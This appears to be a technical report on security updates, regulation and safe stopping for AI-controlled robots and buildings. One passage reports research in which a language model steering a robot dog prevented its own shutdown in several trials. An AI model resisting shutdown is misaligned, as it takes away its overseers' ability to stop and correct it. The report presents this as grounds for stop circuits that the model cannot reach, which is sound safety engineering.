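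Technicians usually update a building at night, when a stopped fan inconveniences few people. The hold should still include working hours, because an empty office puts little load on its ventilation. A two-day hold starting on Friday evening may end before anyone enters the building, while one starting on Tuesday evening covers two working days with staff on hand. A hospital is never empty, so technicians there should update one of two paired ventilation units and leave the other on the old version until the first has run for several days.

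Buildings also need different measures for deciding when to halt a rollout. Useful ones are the number of rooms outside their permitted temperature, complaints from occupants and how often staff override the controls by hand. Updated buildings should restart their equipment at random times, because if 400 buildings each switched on 250 kilowatts of fans and chillers at six in the morning, they would add 100 megawatts to electricity demand at once.

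Updates to buildings need a longer rollout than updates to robots because they have to be tested in different seasons. A release that worked in July has not yet had to protect a heating coil from frost. Technicians can test the logic early by giving the controller a false outdoor reading of −10 °C while the building is empty, then checking that the dampers close and the heating valve opens. This test doesn't show whether the coil gets enough hot water. An owner with buildings in several climates can put one of the coldest in the first winter stage. For a new AI optimiser, the owner might allow only setpoints from 21 to 23 °C until it has run through a summer and a winter, then widen the limits to 20–26 °C.

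Old and new controllers also have to work together during the rollout, which may take months if technicians visit every site. Suppose new firmware sends a room temperature in tenths of a degree, as 235 instead of 23.5. A controller with the old firmware would read this as 235 °C and open the cooling valve fully. The BACnet standard prevents some of these mistakes by attaching a unit to each value, but manufacturers also add their own functions that the standard doesn't cover. New firmware should therefore keep sending and accepting the old format until every controller has the new firmware.

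Each extra version in a building makes testing harder because it adds combinations of sender and receiver. Two versions give four combinations, three give nine, and four give sixteen. Owners can limit the number of versions by finishing one rollout before starting the next and by updating every spare controller in the storeroom to the current version.

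## Security updates after sale: support periods, failed makers and import bans

Even a careful rollout depends on a maker that still writes updates. The support period, during which a maker promises security updates, is often much shorter than the machine's life. A large chiller commonly runs for more than 20 years, and its electronic controls for about 15. Mobile robots can also last a long time. According to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*, Intel has used automated vehicles in its factories for two decades. Some robot makers promise updates for only one year.

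### What makers promise

AgiBot's published schedule guarantees security updates for at least one year from a model's launch. The household robot makers Sunseeker Elite (*security update*), Narwal (*Product Support Policy*, 2024) and Ecovacs (*Device Update*) publish similar promises.

| Maker | Machines | Minimum period of security updates |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Humanoids and other robots | 1 year from launch |
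| Sunseeker Elite | Robot mowers | 1 year from release for some models |
| Narwal | Robot vacuums | 2 years from launch |
| Ecovacs | Robot vacuums | 3 years from launch for certain models |

These are minimums, and a maker may support a product for longer. Sunseeker Elite lists support for one group of mowers from May 2024 to May 2028. But the periods start at launch, so people who buy later get less support. Someone who buys an AgiBot robot ten months after launch has two months of guaranteed updates left. AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) sets a target of a fix or workaround within 90 days of a report where feasible, so a flaw reported on the day of that purchase might not be fixed before the guaranteed updates end. The policy covers safety control modules and AI models as well as whole robots, and it rules out fixes for any product past its published end date.

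A machine can also stay online after its updates stop. Ecovacs promises to keep its app service running until at least the end of 2034. A vacuum launched in 2026 with the minimum three years of updates could therefore stay online for another five years with no promise of security fixes.

Makers publish these dates partly because British law has required them to do so for consumer products since 29 April 2024. The law sets no minimum support period, but it bars makers from shortening one they have published.

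Suppliers of building management systems tend to give longer support, though it still ends before the building's life does. Tridium, the Honeywell company that makes Niagara, stopped supporting NiagaraAX in July 2021, about six years after launching its successor. If each controller gets seven years of support, an owner who wants 20 unbroken years has to buy controllers three times.

Fleet buyers can avoid the worst gaps in security updates by counting the support period from the last delivery. Suppose an operator buys robots of one model over the three years after its launch and keeps each robot for six years. The operator needs updates for nine years after launch, but a promise of three years from launch expires as the last robot arrives.

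### When the maker disappears

In December 2024 the US company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. Its $799 robot, Moxie, talked with children using language models in the cloud, so it could not hold a conversation without the company's servers. Insteon, which made smart switches and controls for homes, shut down its servers without warning in April 2022. Its switches still worked by hand and over local links, but owners lost the app.

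Vorwerk, the German owner of the robot vacuum maker Neato, closed the company in 2023 and promised at least five years of cloud service. It switched the service off in late 2025, citing security and legal requirements that the old systems could no longer meet. The vacuums still clean when someone presses the button, but they have lost the app and their schedules. This outcome is tolerable for security because attackers can no longer hijack the cloud service.

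A machine that still works and stays online after its security updates end is more dangerous than one that stops working or is disconnected. Its owner has little reason to replace it, and newly published flaws are never fixed. Old building controllers are the most common example, and an owner can find them only with a complete inventory.

Sometimes another company buys a failed maker's assets. Aldebaran, the French maker of the humanoid robots Pepper and NAO, failed in June 2025, and the Chinese company Maxvision bought its core assets. Such a buyer may acquire the update servers and signing keys along with the designs, which would give it control over machines whose owners never chose it as a supplier.

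Before it closed, Embodied issued a last update that let its Moxie robot connect to a server in the owner's home, and it released the server software, OpenMoxie, as open source. Owners had to install the update while the company's own servers still ran. The home server also needed an OpenAI account for the conversations, so the robot still depended on an outside company.

Releasing source code lets other engineers find and repair flaws, but they cannot install the repairs on a well-protected robot, which accepts only updates signed by the maker. Publishing the signing key would let them do so, but it would also let any criminal sign updates. A failing maker can instead send one last update that replaces its key with one belonging to the owners or to a successor they trust.

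A company in financial trouble may not do any of this, which is the reason to use escrow. Under an escrow contract, an independent agent holds the source code, build tools and AI model, and gives them to customers if the maker goes bankrupt or stops repairing serious flaws. The signing keys can go to two separate agents so that neither can sign an update alone. Escrow is common for business software, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used it to rescue a robot fleet. An incomplete deposit is useless, so buyers should ask for a yearly test in which an engineer builds a release from the deposit and installs it on one robot.

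Somebody also has to pay for the repairs. If maintaining the software takes four engineers at $150,000 a year each (invented numbers), that costs $600,000 a year. Shared among 10,000 robots, it is $60 per robot a year. For a failed product with 200 robots, it is $3,000 per robot a year, and most owners would probably scrap their robots.

The simplest protection is for a machine to run locally, which a buyer can test before signing by disconnecting it from the internet for a week. Buildings often have this protection already. When BrainBox added its optimiser to Dollar Tree's stores, it left the existing energy management systems in place, so the stores should be able to fall back on them if the optimiser stops running.

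### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's Regulation 2024/2847, will make a one-year promise of security updates hard to justify. It applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a network, including robots and building controllers, and to the maker's cloud services that a product needs to work.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notice. These duties also cover products already on the market.

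The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A maker must then deal with flaws for as long as customers can reasonably expect to use the product, and for at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. The Act's preamble notes that industrial equipment often stays in use much longer, so five years should not be enough for a chiller controller. The maker must tell buyers the month and year in which support ends. It must also keep each security update available for at least ten years, which helps an owner who installs an old spare from storage.

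EU product law generally treats each unit as placed on the market separately, so the five-year support period should run from the sale of the unit, not the launch of the model. If a maker launches a robot in January 2028 and sells it until January 2031, the last buyers should get updates until January 2036. Under a promise of one year from launch, updates could have stopped in January 2029, before most of the robots were sold.

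AgiBot released its disclosure policy on 4 September 2026, a week before the reporting duties began. The policy commits it to submitting flaws to the EU's vulnerability database where appropriate. This suggests the Act is already affecting a Chinese robot maker's practices, though AgiBot would still have to lengthen its one-year minimum for most products it sells in Europe after December 2027.

The Act exempts type-approved motor vehicles, medical devices, certified aircraft equipment and products made solely for defence, which are covered by other rules or by none. Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are also exempt from its main duties unless someone substantially modifies them, so most controllers now in European buildings will never be subject to those duties.

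The Act does little for customers of a failed maker. A company that is closing must warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its users. The preamble encourages makers to release source code when support ends, but nobody has to take over the repairs. Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover will not deter a company that has already run out of money.

### The US ban on new foreign robots

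The United States has focused on where robots are made. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" and power inverters to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Inverters convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current used by the grid. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone may import or sell them, and equipment on the list cannot get it. The FCC (2026) says that the ban applies only to new models, so shops may still sell previously authorised models and owners may still use them. It also says that the ban does not restrict what federal agencies buy.

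*FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, an analysis by the US law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that a group of agencies convened by the White House judged the risk, and that the law then required the FCC to act on that judgement rather than make its own.

The robot entry covers machines that move on the ground, work at a distance from a human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. They must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls their navigation, data collection or remote commands. Humanoids, warehouse robots and many robot vacuums fit this description. Road vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms are exempt, and drones have had their own entry since December 2025. A vision-language-action model can therefore bring a wheeled robot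 under the ban, but not a fixed industrial arm.

The law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition of "foreign-produced". A robot counts as domestic only if its maker manufactures it in the United States and US components make up more than 65 per cent of the total component cost, or 75 per cent from 2029. Components from allied countries do not count towards the threshold. A robot assembled in Ohio with $20,000 of components, $14,000 of them American, would be domestic in 2028 but foreign in 2029, because its US share is 70 per cent.

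The agencies' two reasons were that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security, and that intruders could use the robots to spy on people or seize control of them. Squire Patton Boggs lists the agencies' evidence for the second reason, including a flaw that let a remote attacker take over certain humanoids and spread to others nearby, and a reported backdoor in four-legged robots. The flaw closely resembles UniPwn. The agencies also cited a breach of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). For inverters, they cited a maker that had remotely disabled units it had sold.

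On 20 August the FCC (2026) narrowed the inverter entry to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid, because the failure of any other kind has only local effects. It also exempted inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit.

### Exemptions for approved makers

A maker can apply for a "conditional approval". For robots, only the Department of War, the US defence department, can grant one. Applications close on 1 January 2028. The maker must disclose its owners, its component suppliers, the origin of its software and who is responsible for updates. It must also present a plan to set up or expand production in the United States.

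The first approvals went to the Swedish mower maker Husqvarna and the Indian warehouse-robot maker ANSCER in September 2026. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* notes that neither approval has an expiry date, though both companies must keep to their production plans. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports five more by late October, four for US companies and one for a South Korean company. None of the seven approvals went to a Chinese company. In practice, the ban may therefore become mainly a ban on Chinese robots, which Squire Patton Boggs says Reuters' sources expected.

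### The update waiver and 2029

The listing nearly cut off security updates for robots already in use. Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred makers from using the procedures for changing an authorised device if it is covered equipment. Once robots joined the list, this would have blocked even patches for every foreign model already sold. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day as the listing, suspends this effect until at least 1 January 2029.

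The waiver permits software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including those that repair flaws or keep a device working with new operating systems. An update that lets a warehouse robot do a new task fits that wording less clearly. This gives makers another reason to release security repairs separately from new AI models.

Makers still need an individual waiver to change a robot's hardware, even if they only want to build it with a different sensor because a supplier has stopped making the original. Cooley (2026), another law firm, expects such waivers to exclude changes that improve performance or replace a US part with a foreign one. The FCC granted the first hardware waiver for robots to Intel on 22 October 2026, for automated vehicles in its factories. Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) reports that the waiver lasts one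 year and was granted to avoid "potential disruptions" to chip production. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) adds that the nature of the changes is confidential, so other operators can learn little from the case.

A robot bought in July 2026 and kept for six years will still be in use in mid-2032, about three and a half years after the waiver's guaranteed period ends. In 2029, the FCC could extend the waiver, as it did in May 2026 for drones and routers. It could also make the permission permanent. A rulemaking it opened in July includes a proposal to allow basic software and hardware updates even for covered equipment, which was still pending in November. If the FCC did neither, the old prohibition would return, and makers could not legally repair robots that US operators were still allowed to keep.

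That last outcome would also clash with European law. A maker that sold the same robot in Europe and the United States in 2028 would have to send a patch to its European customers in 2030 and withhold it from its American ones. The FCC has described patches as a matter of public safety in three successive waivers, so it seems unlikely to let this happen deliberately, but an operator planning a purchase has only the 2029 date in writing.

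The FCC could also end the import and sale of models it has already authorised. Mondaq's *FCC Seeks Comment On Limiting Continued Importation And Marketing* (2026) describes a procedure for this, adopted in October 2025. The FCC used it against Huawei and others in June 2026 and proposed using it for foreign drones in July. The procedure requires public comment first and does not stop people from using equipment they already own. For robots, it would mainly affect operators who expect to add more of the same model to their fleets.

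### Does the ban make robots safer?

Supporters of the ban argue for acting before foreign robots become indispensable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* compares them with the foreign telecoms equipment that became embedded in US networks. The comparison is a good one, since the budget for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in smaller American networks is about $5 billion. Few humanoids do real work yet, so keeping new ones out now costs much less than removing them would later. The think tank also welcomes the protected market that the ban creates for American makers.

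Those makers welcome it too. Brendan Schulman, head of policy at the US robot maker Boston Dynamics, praises the decision as bold leadership in a collection of endorsements published by the FCC. His company competes with Unitree, so his praise deserves less weight, but that does not refute the security argument.

Law360's *FCC Nat'l Security Clampdown Draws Rare Industry Rebukes* reports that industry leaders who like the FCC's deregulation elsewhere have objected to its import restrictions. Squire Patton Boggs identifies a weakness in the reasoning for the ban, which covers every foreign country although the evidence is mostly about China. The approvals for Swedish, Indian and South Korean makers partly answer this objection, but each applicant still has to promise production in the United States, which has more to do with industrial policy than with the security of its robots.

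Researchers also complain about import limits. *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports a proposal to lower the number of unauthorised covered devices an organisation may import under one exception from 4,000 to 40. Forty robots are plenty for a laboratory that wants to take one apart and look for flaws, so the lower limit would probably hurt large trials more than security research.

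The more serious problem is that the ban depends on where a robot was built, but most weaknesses in robot fleets are in software, keys and cloud services. Sidley points out that foreign design does not bring a robot under the ban. A robot built in Ohio from American parts could run an AI model trained in Shenzhen, get its updates from a server there, and still not be banned. The Department of War asks about software and updates only when a maker applies for an exemption, so a Swedish mower with an exemption may have been checked more closely than a humanoid built in the US.

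The ban may even keep weaker designs on sale. If a foreign maker moves its keys into a security chip in next year's model, it needs approval to sell that model in the United States, but it can keep selling the old model, which lacks the chip.

Building the Shark vacuum in the United States would not have prevented its security flaw, because the mistake was in the cloud permissions of SharkNinja, an American company. The ban does reduce the risk that a foreign government orders a maker to misuse its own update channel, which better engineering cannot remove, but only for machines not yet sold. It does not require domestic makers to repair anything, and no general US federal law sets a minimum support period for robots, so an American maker can still stop issuing security updates a year after launch.

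## Bringing one machine or building to a safe stop

If an operator can't wait for a repair, because the maker has gone out of business or an attack is moving faster than the update, the remaining option is to stop the machine. Cutting its power can be dangerous, since a drone would fall and a two-legged robot would topple over. Engineers therefore plan for a safe state, the condition in which a stopped machine or building does the least harm.

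| Machine | What a total loss of power does | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Brakes lock the joints, though the gripper may drop its load | Motionless, brakes on, load held |
| Two-legged robot | It falls, perhaps onto someone | Sitting or lying down, then without power |
| Driverless car | It comes to rest in a traffic lane | Parked out of the lane with its hazard lights on |
| Drone | It drops | On the ground, away from people |
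| Occupied building | Ventilation stops, along with any smoke fans that lack backup power | Local controls running, exits usable, smoke control ready |

The safest way to stop a machine can depend on the circumstances. A car that detects a fault on a railway crossing should drive off the crossing before it stops. If a factory arm has pinned someone against a table, locking its brakes keeps the person trapped, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand.

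A building cannot safely be switched off while people are inside. Smoke control uses fans and dampers to keep smoke out of the stairs, electric locks must let people leave, and laboratories and some hospital rooms need constant ventilation. Stopping an AI-controlled building therefore normally means removing the AI's influence and leaving the building's other systems running.

### Stop categories and emergency stops

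IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They differ in what happens to the power of the actuators, the motors and cylinders that move the machine. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes the same three categories in the US standard NFPA 79:

- Category 0 removes the power at once, and the machine coasts or its mechanical brakes stop it.
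- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Motor makers build stop categories 0 and 1 into their drives. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches category 0 to a function called safe torque off (STO) and category 1 to SS1-t. With SS1-t, the drive brakes the motor for a fixed time and then removes its torque, even if the braking has failed.

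ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the rules for emergency stops. It allows only stop categories 0 and 1, because a machine that still has power could move again. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, but it must not hinder fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine. An emergency stop may supplement guards and other protection but must not replace them.

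These rules lead to different choices for different machines:

| Machine | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small robot vacuum | 0 | It is light and slow and can't fall over, so the simplest circuit is the best |
| Factory arm moving a heavy part | 1 | The motors can slow the part smoothly before the brakes lock |
| Two-legged robot | 1 | It needs power to lower itself to the floor |
| Arm that pauses whenever a worker reaches into its area | 2 for the pause, 1 for the emergency button | It can resume quickly after a pause, but an emergency stop has to end without power |

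The factory arm also needs category 0 as a fallback, because a controlled stop fails if the drive is faulty. The categories were not written for road traffic or flight, though a drone that lands and then switches off its rotors follows the same sequence as category 1.

### Robots that have to balance

Two-legged robots fit these rules badly. ISO 13850 requires that a stop create no additional hazards and that nobody have to consider the consequences before pressing the button. If pressing it makes a 60-kilogram robot collapse, a person standing beside the robot has good reason to hesitate.

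A better design stops different parts in different ways. Suppose a humanoid needs two seconds to kneel. When someone presses the button, the safety controller stops the arms immediately, because they may be crushing something, and signals the robot to kneel. After 2.5 seconds the controller cuts all power, whether or not the robot has finished kneeling. The time limit matters because a learned network may control the robot's balance, as in Figure's Helix 02, and the fault may lie in that network. In that case the robot could still fall, so people should stay at least its full height away while the robot is working.

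ISO's draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards do not fully cover these robots. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address robots in industrial settings.

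In mid-2026 the text was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies comment. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which points to publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

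The standard will also be limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it will leave out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It would not cover a humanoid greeting customers in a shop, although parks and shops account for much of the recent growth in shipments. A second part, on fitting the robots into particular workplaces, is planned. Until then, buyers can ask the maker to demonstrate the stop button while the robot is walking, carrying a load and climbing a step.

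### Stopping distance and heartbeats

A wheeled warehouse robot can't fall over as easily, but it needs room to stop. If it travels at speed v, takes time t to react and brakes at a rate a, its stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², this gives:

1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.3 + 1.125 ≈ 1.4 m

The robot takes 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 seconds to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers about 2.6 metres in that time, and the robot also moves forward as it stops, so its scanner has to detect them from about 4 metres away. Halving the robot's speed cuts its own stopping distance to about 0.4 metres, which is why many robots slow down when a person is near and stop only if the person comes closer.

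The calculation assumes that the stop signal arrives, which it won't if the network fails. Operators therefore use a heartbeat, a signal sent to the machine at regular intervals. If the heartbeat stops arriving, the machine acts on its own, usually by stopping. The robot has to wait to distinguish a lost connection from a late signal, and it keeps moving while it waits. A one-second wait adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance, for a total of about 2.9 metres.

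A shorter wait reduces this distance but causes more false stops. Suppose a controller at the warehouse sends ten heartbeats a second, and the wireless network loses 1 per cent of them at random. The controller sends 288,000 heartbeats in an eight-hour shift.

| Robot stops after | Extra distance, at most | False stops per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 missed heartbeats | 0.3 m | About 29 |
| 3 missed heartbeats | 0.45 m | About 0.3 |
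| 5 missed heartbeats | 0.75 m | About 0.00003 |
| 10 missed heartbeats | 1.5 m | Practically none |

Three to five missed heartbeats look like a good compromise here. In practice, heartbeats are lost in bursts, for instance when a robot passes behind a metal rack, so the actual number of false stops would be higher. The operator should measure the losses along the robot's routes before choosing a limit.

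The program that supervises the robots should send each heartbeat itself, and only after completing its checks. If a separate background program sends it, the signal may continue after the supervising program has frozen. A heartbeat does not replace the scanner or the emergency button, which act locally without waiting for the network.

When the heartbeat stops, a machine or building should enter its own safe state. A warehouse robot can brake where it is, but a drone should fly to a landing place and a building should return to its own schedule.

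### Keeping the AI model out of the stop path

In a sound design, the emergency button connects to the safety controller, which signals the motor drives directly. The AI model may receive notice of the stop so that it doesn't keep planning, but the stop doesn't depend on its response.

One reason is delay. A model that computes three times a second may not read a stop command for a third of a second, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels another half metre in that time. The model may also have sent a chunk of future movements that a lower layer is still carrying out. Another reason is that the model itself may have failed, or an intruder may have changed it. A language model also has to interpret a spoken "stop" like any other instruction, and noise or a conflicting task could affect the result.

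The model might also interfere with the stop. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model steering a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Google DeepMind researchers attributed similar results in an earlier, purely virtual test to unclear instructions, and a small replication published by BlueDot supports that explanation. Even if they are right, better instructions are a weak basis for a safety function, because any later update to the model could change how it responds to them. Putting the stop on a separate circuit that the model can neither read nor write avoids this problem.

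This separation has to include the safety controller's settings. If the model's computer can raise the speed limit or switch off the scanner, an independent stop button gives less protection than it seems to.

Buildings can use the same separation. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe an AI controller for the cooling valves of a hotel. The learning software has no connection to the building management system (BMS). It sends advice to a separate service, the only program that can write to the BMS. That service writes only for units that staff have marked as live. Fixed rules, with no learned parts, limit each valve's movement to 10 percentage points every five minutes.

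Other fixed rules decide when the AI may take control. Each unit starts in shadow mode, a silent trial. It can become active after at least five hours if its predicted rate of violations is below 40 per cent, or if an operator promotes it. It returns to shadow mode automatically if the measured rate reaches 60 per cent. The gap between the limits stops a unit from switching back and forth, but a 60 per cent limit would catch only gross failures. The return to shadow mode is also untested in real use, because the AI had so far run only in shadow mode, on 104 units.

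Under the limit on valve changes, a valve that is 90 per cent open would need nine steps, or 45 minutes, to close. The delay is useful against a bad command from the AI but much too long in an emergency, so commands from staff and the fire system have to bypass the limit.

### BACnet's 16 priorities

BACnet, the protocol that connects building devices, already has most of what is needed to take an AI optimiser out of a building's controls. A fan may receive commands from a schedule, an optimiser, a technician and a fire panel at the same time. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains that BACnet gives each commandable value, such as a fan's speed, 16 slots, ranked from 1 (highest priority) to 16 (lowest). The device uses the value in the highest-priority filled slot. If all 16 are empty, it uses a stored default, Relinquish_Default.

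Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* lists the standard names for the priority levels. Level 1 is for manual life safety, 2 for automatic life safety, 5 for critical equipment control, 6 for minimum on and off times, and 8 for manual operators. The owner can assign most of the others. In this invented example, an office's exhaust fan takes commands from the fire panel at level 2, an AI optimiser at level 12 and a local schedule at level 16. The values are fan speeds in per cent.

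| Event | Level 2: fire panel | Level 12: optimiser | Level 16: schedule | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal working day | Empty | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| Fire panel detects smoke | 100 | 35 | 60 | 100 |
| Smoke alarm ends | Empty | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| Staff withdraw the optimiser's command | Empty | Empty | 60 | 60 |
| Schedule changes to night mode | Empty | Empty | 20 | 20 |

Staff withdraw a command by writing the special value NULL to its slot, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* describes. The fan then goes from 35 to 60 per cent without stopping, and at night it follows the schedule down to 20 per cent. The fire panel can take over at any time.

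A common mistake is to write the desired speed, rather than NULL, to level 12. If staff write 60, the fan runs at the right speed for the rest of the day but stays at 60 all night, because that command still overrides the schedule. Schneider Electric's *How to Relinquish a BACnet point/value at a given priority* (2018) describes a fault of this kind, in which a schedule can't change a value until someone withdraws an old, higher-priority command.

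The optimiser's settings can also disrupt the handover. If it doesn't specify a priority, BACnet uses 16, so in this example the optimiser would overwrite the schedule's command. When the optimiser withdrew its command, every slot would be empty, and the fan would run at the default speed until the schedule next wrote a value. Some values have no priority slots. According to Siemens, a new command to one of these replaces the old value, leaving no earlier value to return to. Staff should record the original value of every such setpoint before connecting an optimiser.

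Restarting a controller doesn't reliably clear old commands. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* says all the slots become empty on restart, but 75F's *MyStat as a BACnet Server* says its thermostat reboots without losing values written over BACnet. An owner therefore has to test each type of device.

Staff must also prevent the optimiser from writing again. They should disable its account or block its connection before withdrawing its commands from every value on its list. If they withdraw the commands first, an optimiser that updates every five minutes could refill the first slots before they have emptied the last.

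### When the optimiser falls silent

An optimiser that crashes can't withdraw its commands, and BACnet devices normally keep applying the last one they received. If the optimiser crashed at night after setting a fan to 10 per cent, the office could be stuffy all the next day. Buildings therefore need heartbeats too, though with longer timeouts than robots.

Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024) describes a timeout for heating and cooling equipment. If the central system sends no occupancy command for 15 minutes (the owner can adjust this), the local controller switches to its "occupied" mode. That mode may waste energy if the building is empty, but it avoids leaving people without proper heating or ventilation.

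The local schedule needs protection because it may have to run the building for weeks. The *BAS Master Sequence of Operations* (2021) of SMU, a university in Texas, requires an air-handling unit to run whenever any zone is occupied, and to shut down and raise an alarm if a frost sensor trips. Neither rule needs an AI model or an internet connection.

Field experience suggests that buildings can routinely switch between AI and local control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports experiments with an AI agent at a university's cooling plant and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers had the BMS modified so that it could switch safely between the agent and its normal rules, then alternated the two daily for three months, which implies up to about 90 handovers per site. They excluded the two hours after each handover from their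 energy comparison so that one controller's effects would not distort the other's results. A building will probably take an hour or two to settle after a handover.

The experiments also showed why a local fallback should always be available. The agent had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's condition, and sometimes these conflicted and left no permitted action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the agent then handed control back to the local rules. This works only if the agent recognises the problem, so an independent timer or a member of staff must also be able to return control to those rules.

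A sudden change can strain equipment, particularly if several chillers start at once. In its data-centre cooling system, DeepMind (2018) made the transfer from AI control back to local rules gradual. The local controls also checked every AI instruction against their own limits, and human operators could leave AI mode at any time.

### Testing the stop

A stop circuit can fail without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it on a normal day. Suppose a circuit has a 2 per cent chance per year of developing a hidden fault. If staff test it once a year, a fault remains hidden for six months on average, and the chance that the circuit is dead when someone needs it is about:

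0.02 × 0.5 = 1 per cent

Monthly tests cut this to about 0.08 per cent. A test should trigger the stop under the worst normal conditions, such as full speed, the heaviest load and a smooth floor, and measure the stopping distance. Staff should test the button, the scanner and the loss of the heartbeat separately, since one may work while another has failed. An overhead harness can catch a humanoid if it falls during a test.

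A status screen alone does not prove that a stop has worked. In tests during development, Ali and colleagues found that 78 of 104 hotel units were labelled active although the software was sending them no commands. That error was harmless, but the reverse error would leave an AI in control of units that staff believed they had stopped. In a building, the tester should check the priority slots and then watch the fan or valve respond.

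### False stops and disabled stops

Every false stop gives staff a reason to disable or weaken the protection. With the two-heartbeat limit in the earlier table, a robot would stop about 29 times per shift and lose nearly an hour if each restart took two minutes. A supervisor under pressure might then lengthen the timeout to ten seconds, which would let the robot travel 15 metres after losing its signal before it began to brake.

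Telling staff not to do this rarely works while the false stops continue. The operator should count the false stops by cause and location and fix the most frequent cause first, which may be a gap in the Wi-Fi or a scanner that reacts to hanging plastic. A shroud around the emergency button keeps people from bumping it. Slowing the robot in crowded areas also allows a longer timeout without a longer stopping distance.

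Technicians sometimes have to bypass a protection, for example to move a robot that has stopped against a wall. The bypass should require a physical key, limit the robot to a very low speed and end automatically after a few minutes. The robot should also log each use. If one site uses the bypass far more often than others, its robots probably have an unrepaired fault.

### Starting again

Releasing the emergency button must allow a restart without starting the machine. ISO 13850 calls for someone to inspect the machine before resetting it, and a separate command then starts it. Otherwise a robot could start moving as soon as a technician released the button beside it.

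When an AI-controlled robot restarts after a stop, its software should discard any movements it had already planned, because people and objects may have moved since. The robot has to work out its position again and check whether it is still holding something. The fleet backend should require confirmation before it resends the interrupted task, since that task may have caused the stop.

Staff can restore the AI's control of a building more gradually. They can first return the optimiser to shadow mode, then let it control one floor within narrow limits, and then restore the rest. There is little reason to hurry, because the local schedule keeps the building usable in the meantime.

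### RAND's proposal for shutdown receivers

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND propose that governments require mobile robots to carry wireless receivers that can trigger a safe shutdown. This would help if a robot malfunctioned in a public place and nobody could safely reach its stop button. Vermeer and colleagues recognise that robots need different kinds of shutdown. A ground robot that enters a crowded square could stop and wait, but a drone needs somewhere to land or, failing that, to crash without killing anyone.

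They therefore rank the aims of a shutdown. The robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then move to a safe area to await repair. Local transmitters could direct it to such areas and away from places such as oil refineries.

The ranking is sensible, but a malfunctioning robot may be unable to follow it, because to avoid people it has to detect them and steer using cameras and software that may have failed. A simple receiver wired to the safety controller can reliably make a ground robot brake. A drone would need a second flight controller with its own sensors to come down safely, which adds weight and cost. The proposal is therefore much easier to carry out for delivery robots than for drones.

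A receiver also gives attackers a new target. An attacker who imitated the shutdown signal could stop an ambulance robot in a hospital corridor or force down a drone, and one who jammed it could prevent a genuine shutdown. A heartbeat signal would partly solve the jamming problem, because the robot would stop when the heartbeat disappeared. To comply with the paper's own ban on unauthorised wireless reception, the receiver would have to accept only signed commands and be able only to start a shutdown, so that an intruder couldn't use it to steer the robot or change its software.

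The EU's Machinery Regulation takes a similar approach to autonomous mobile machinery. According to HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, it requires a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. That supervisor works for the operator, however, whereas RAND's receivers could also respond to public authorities.

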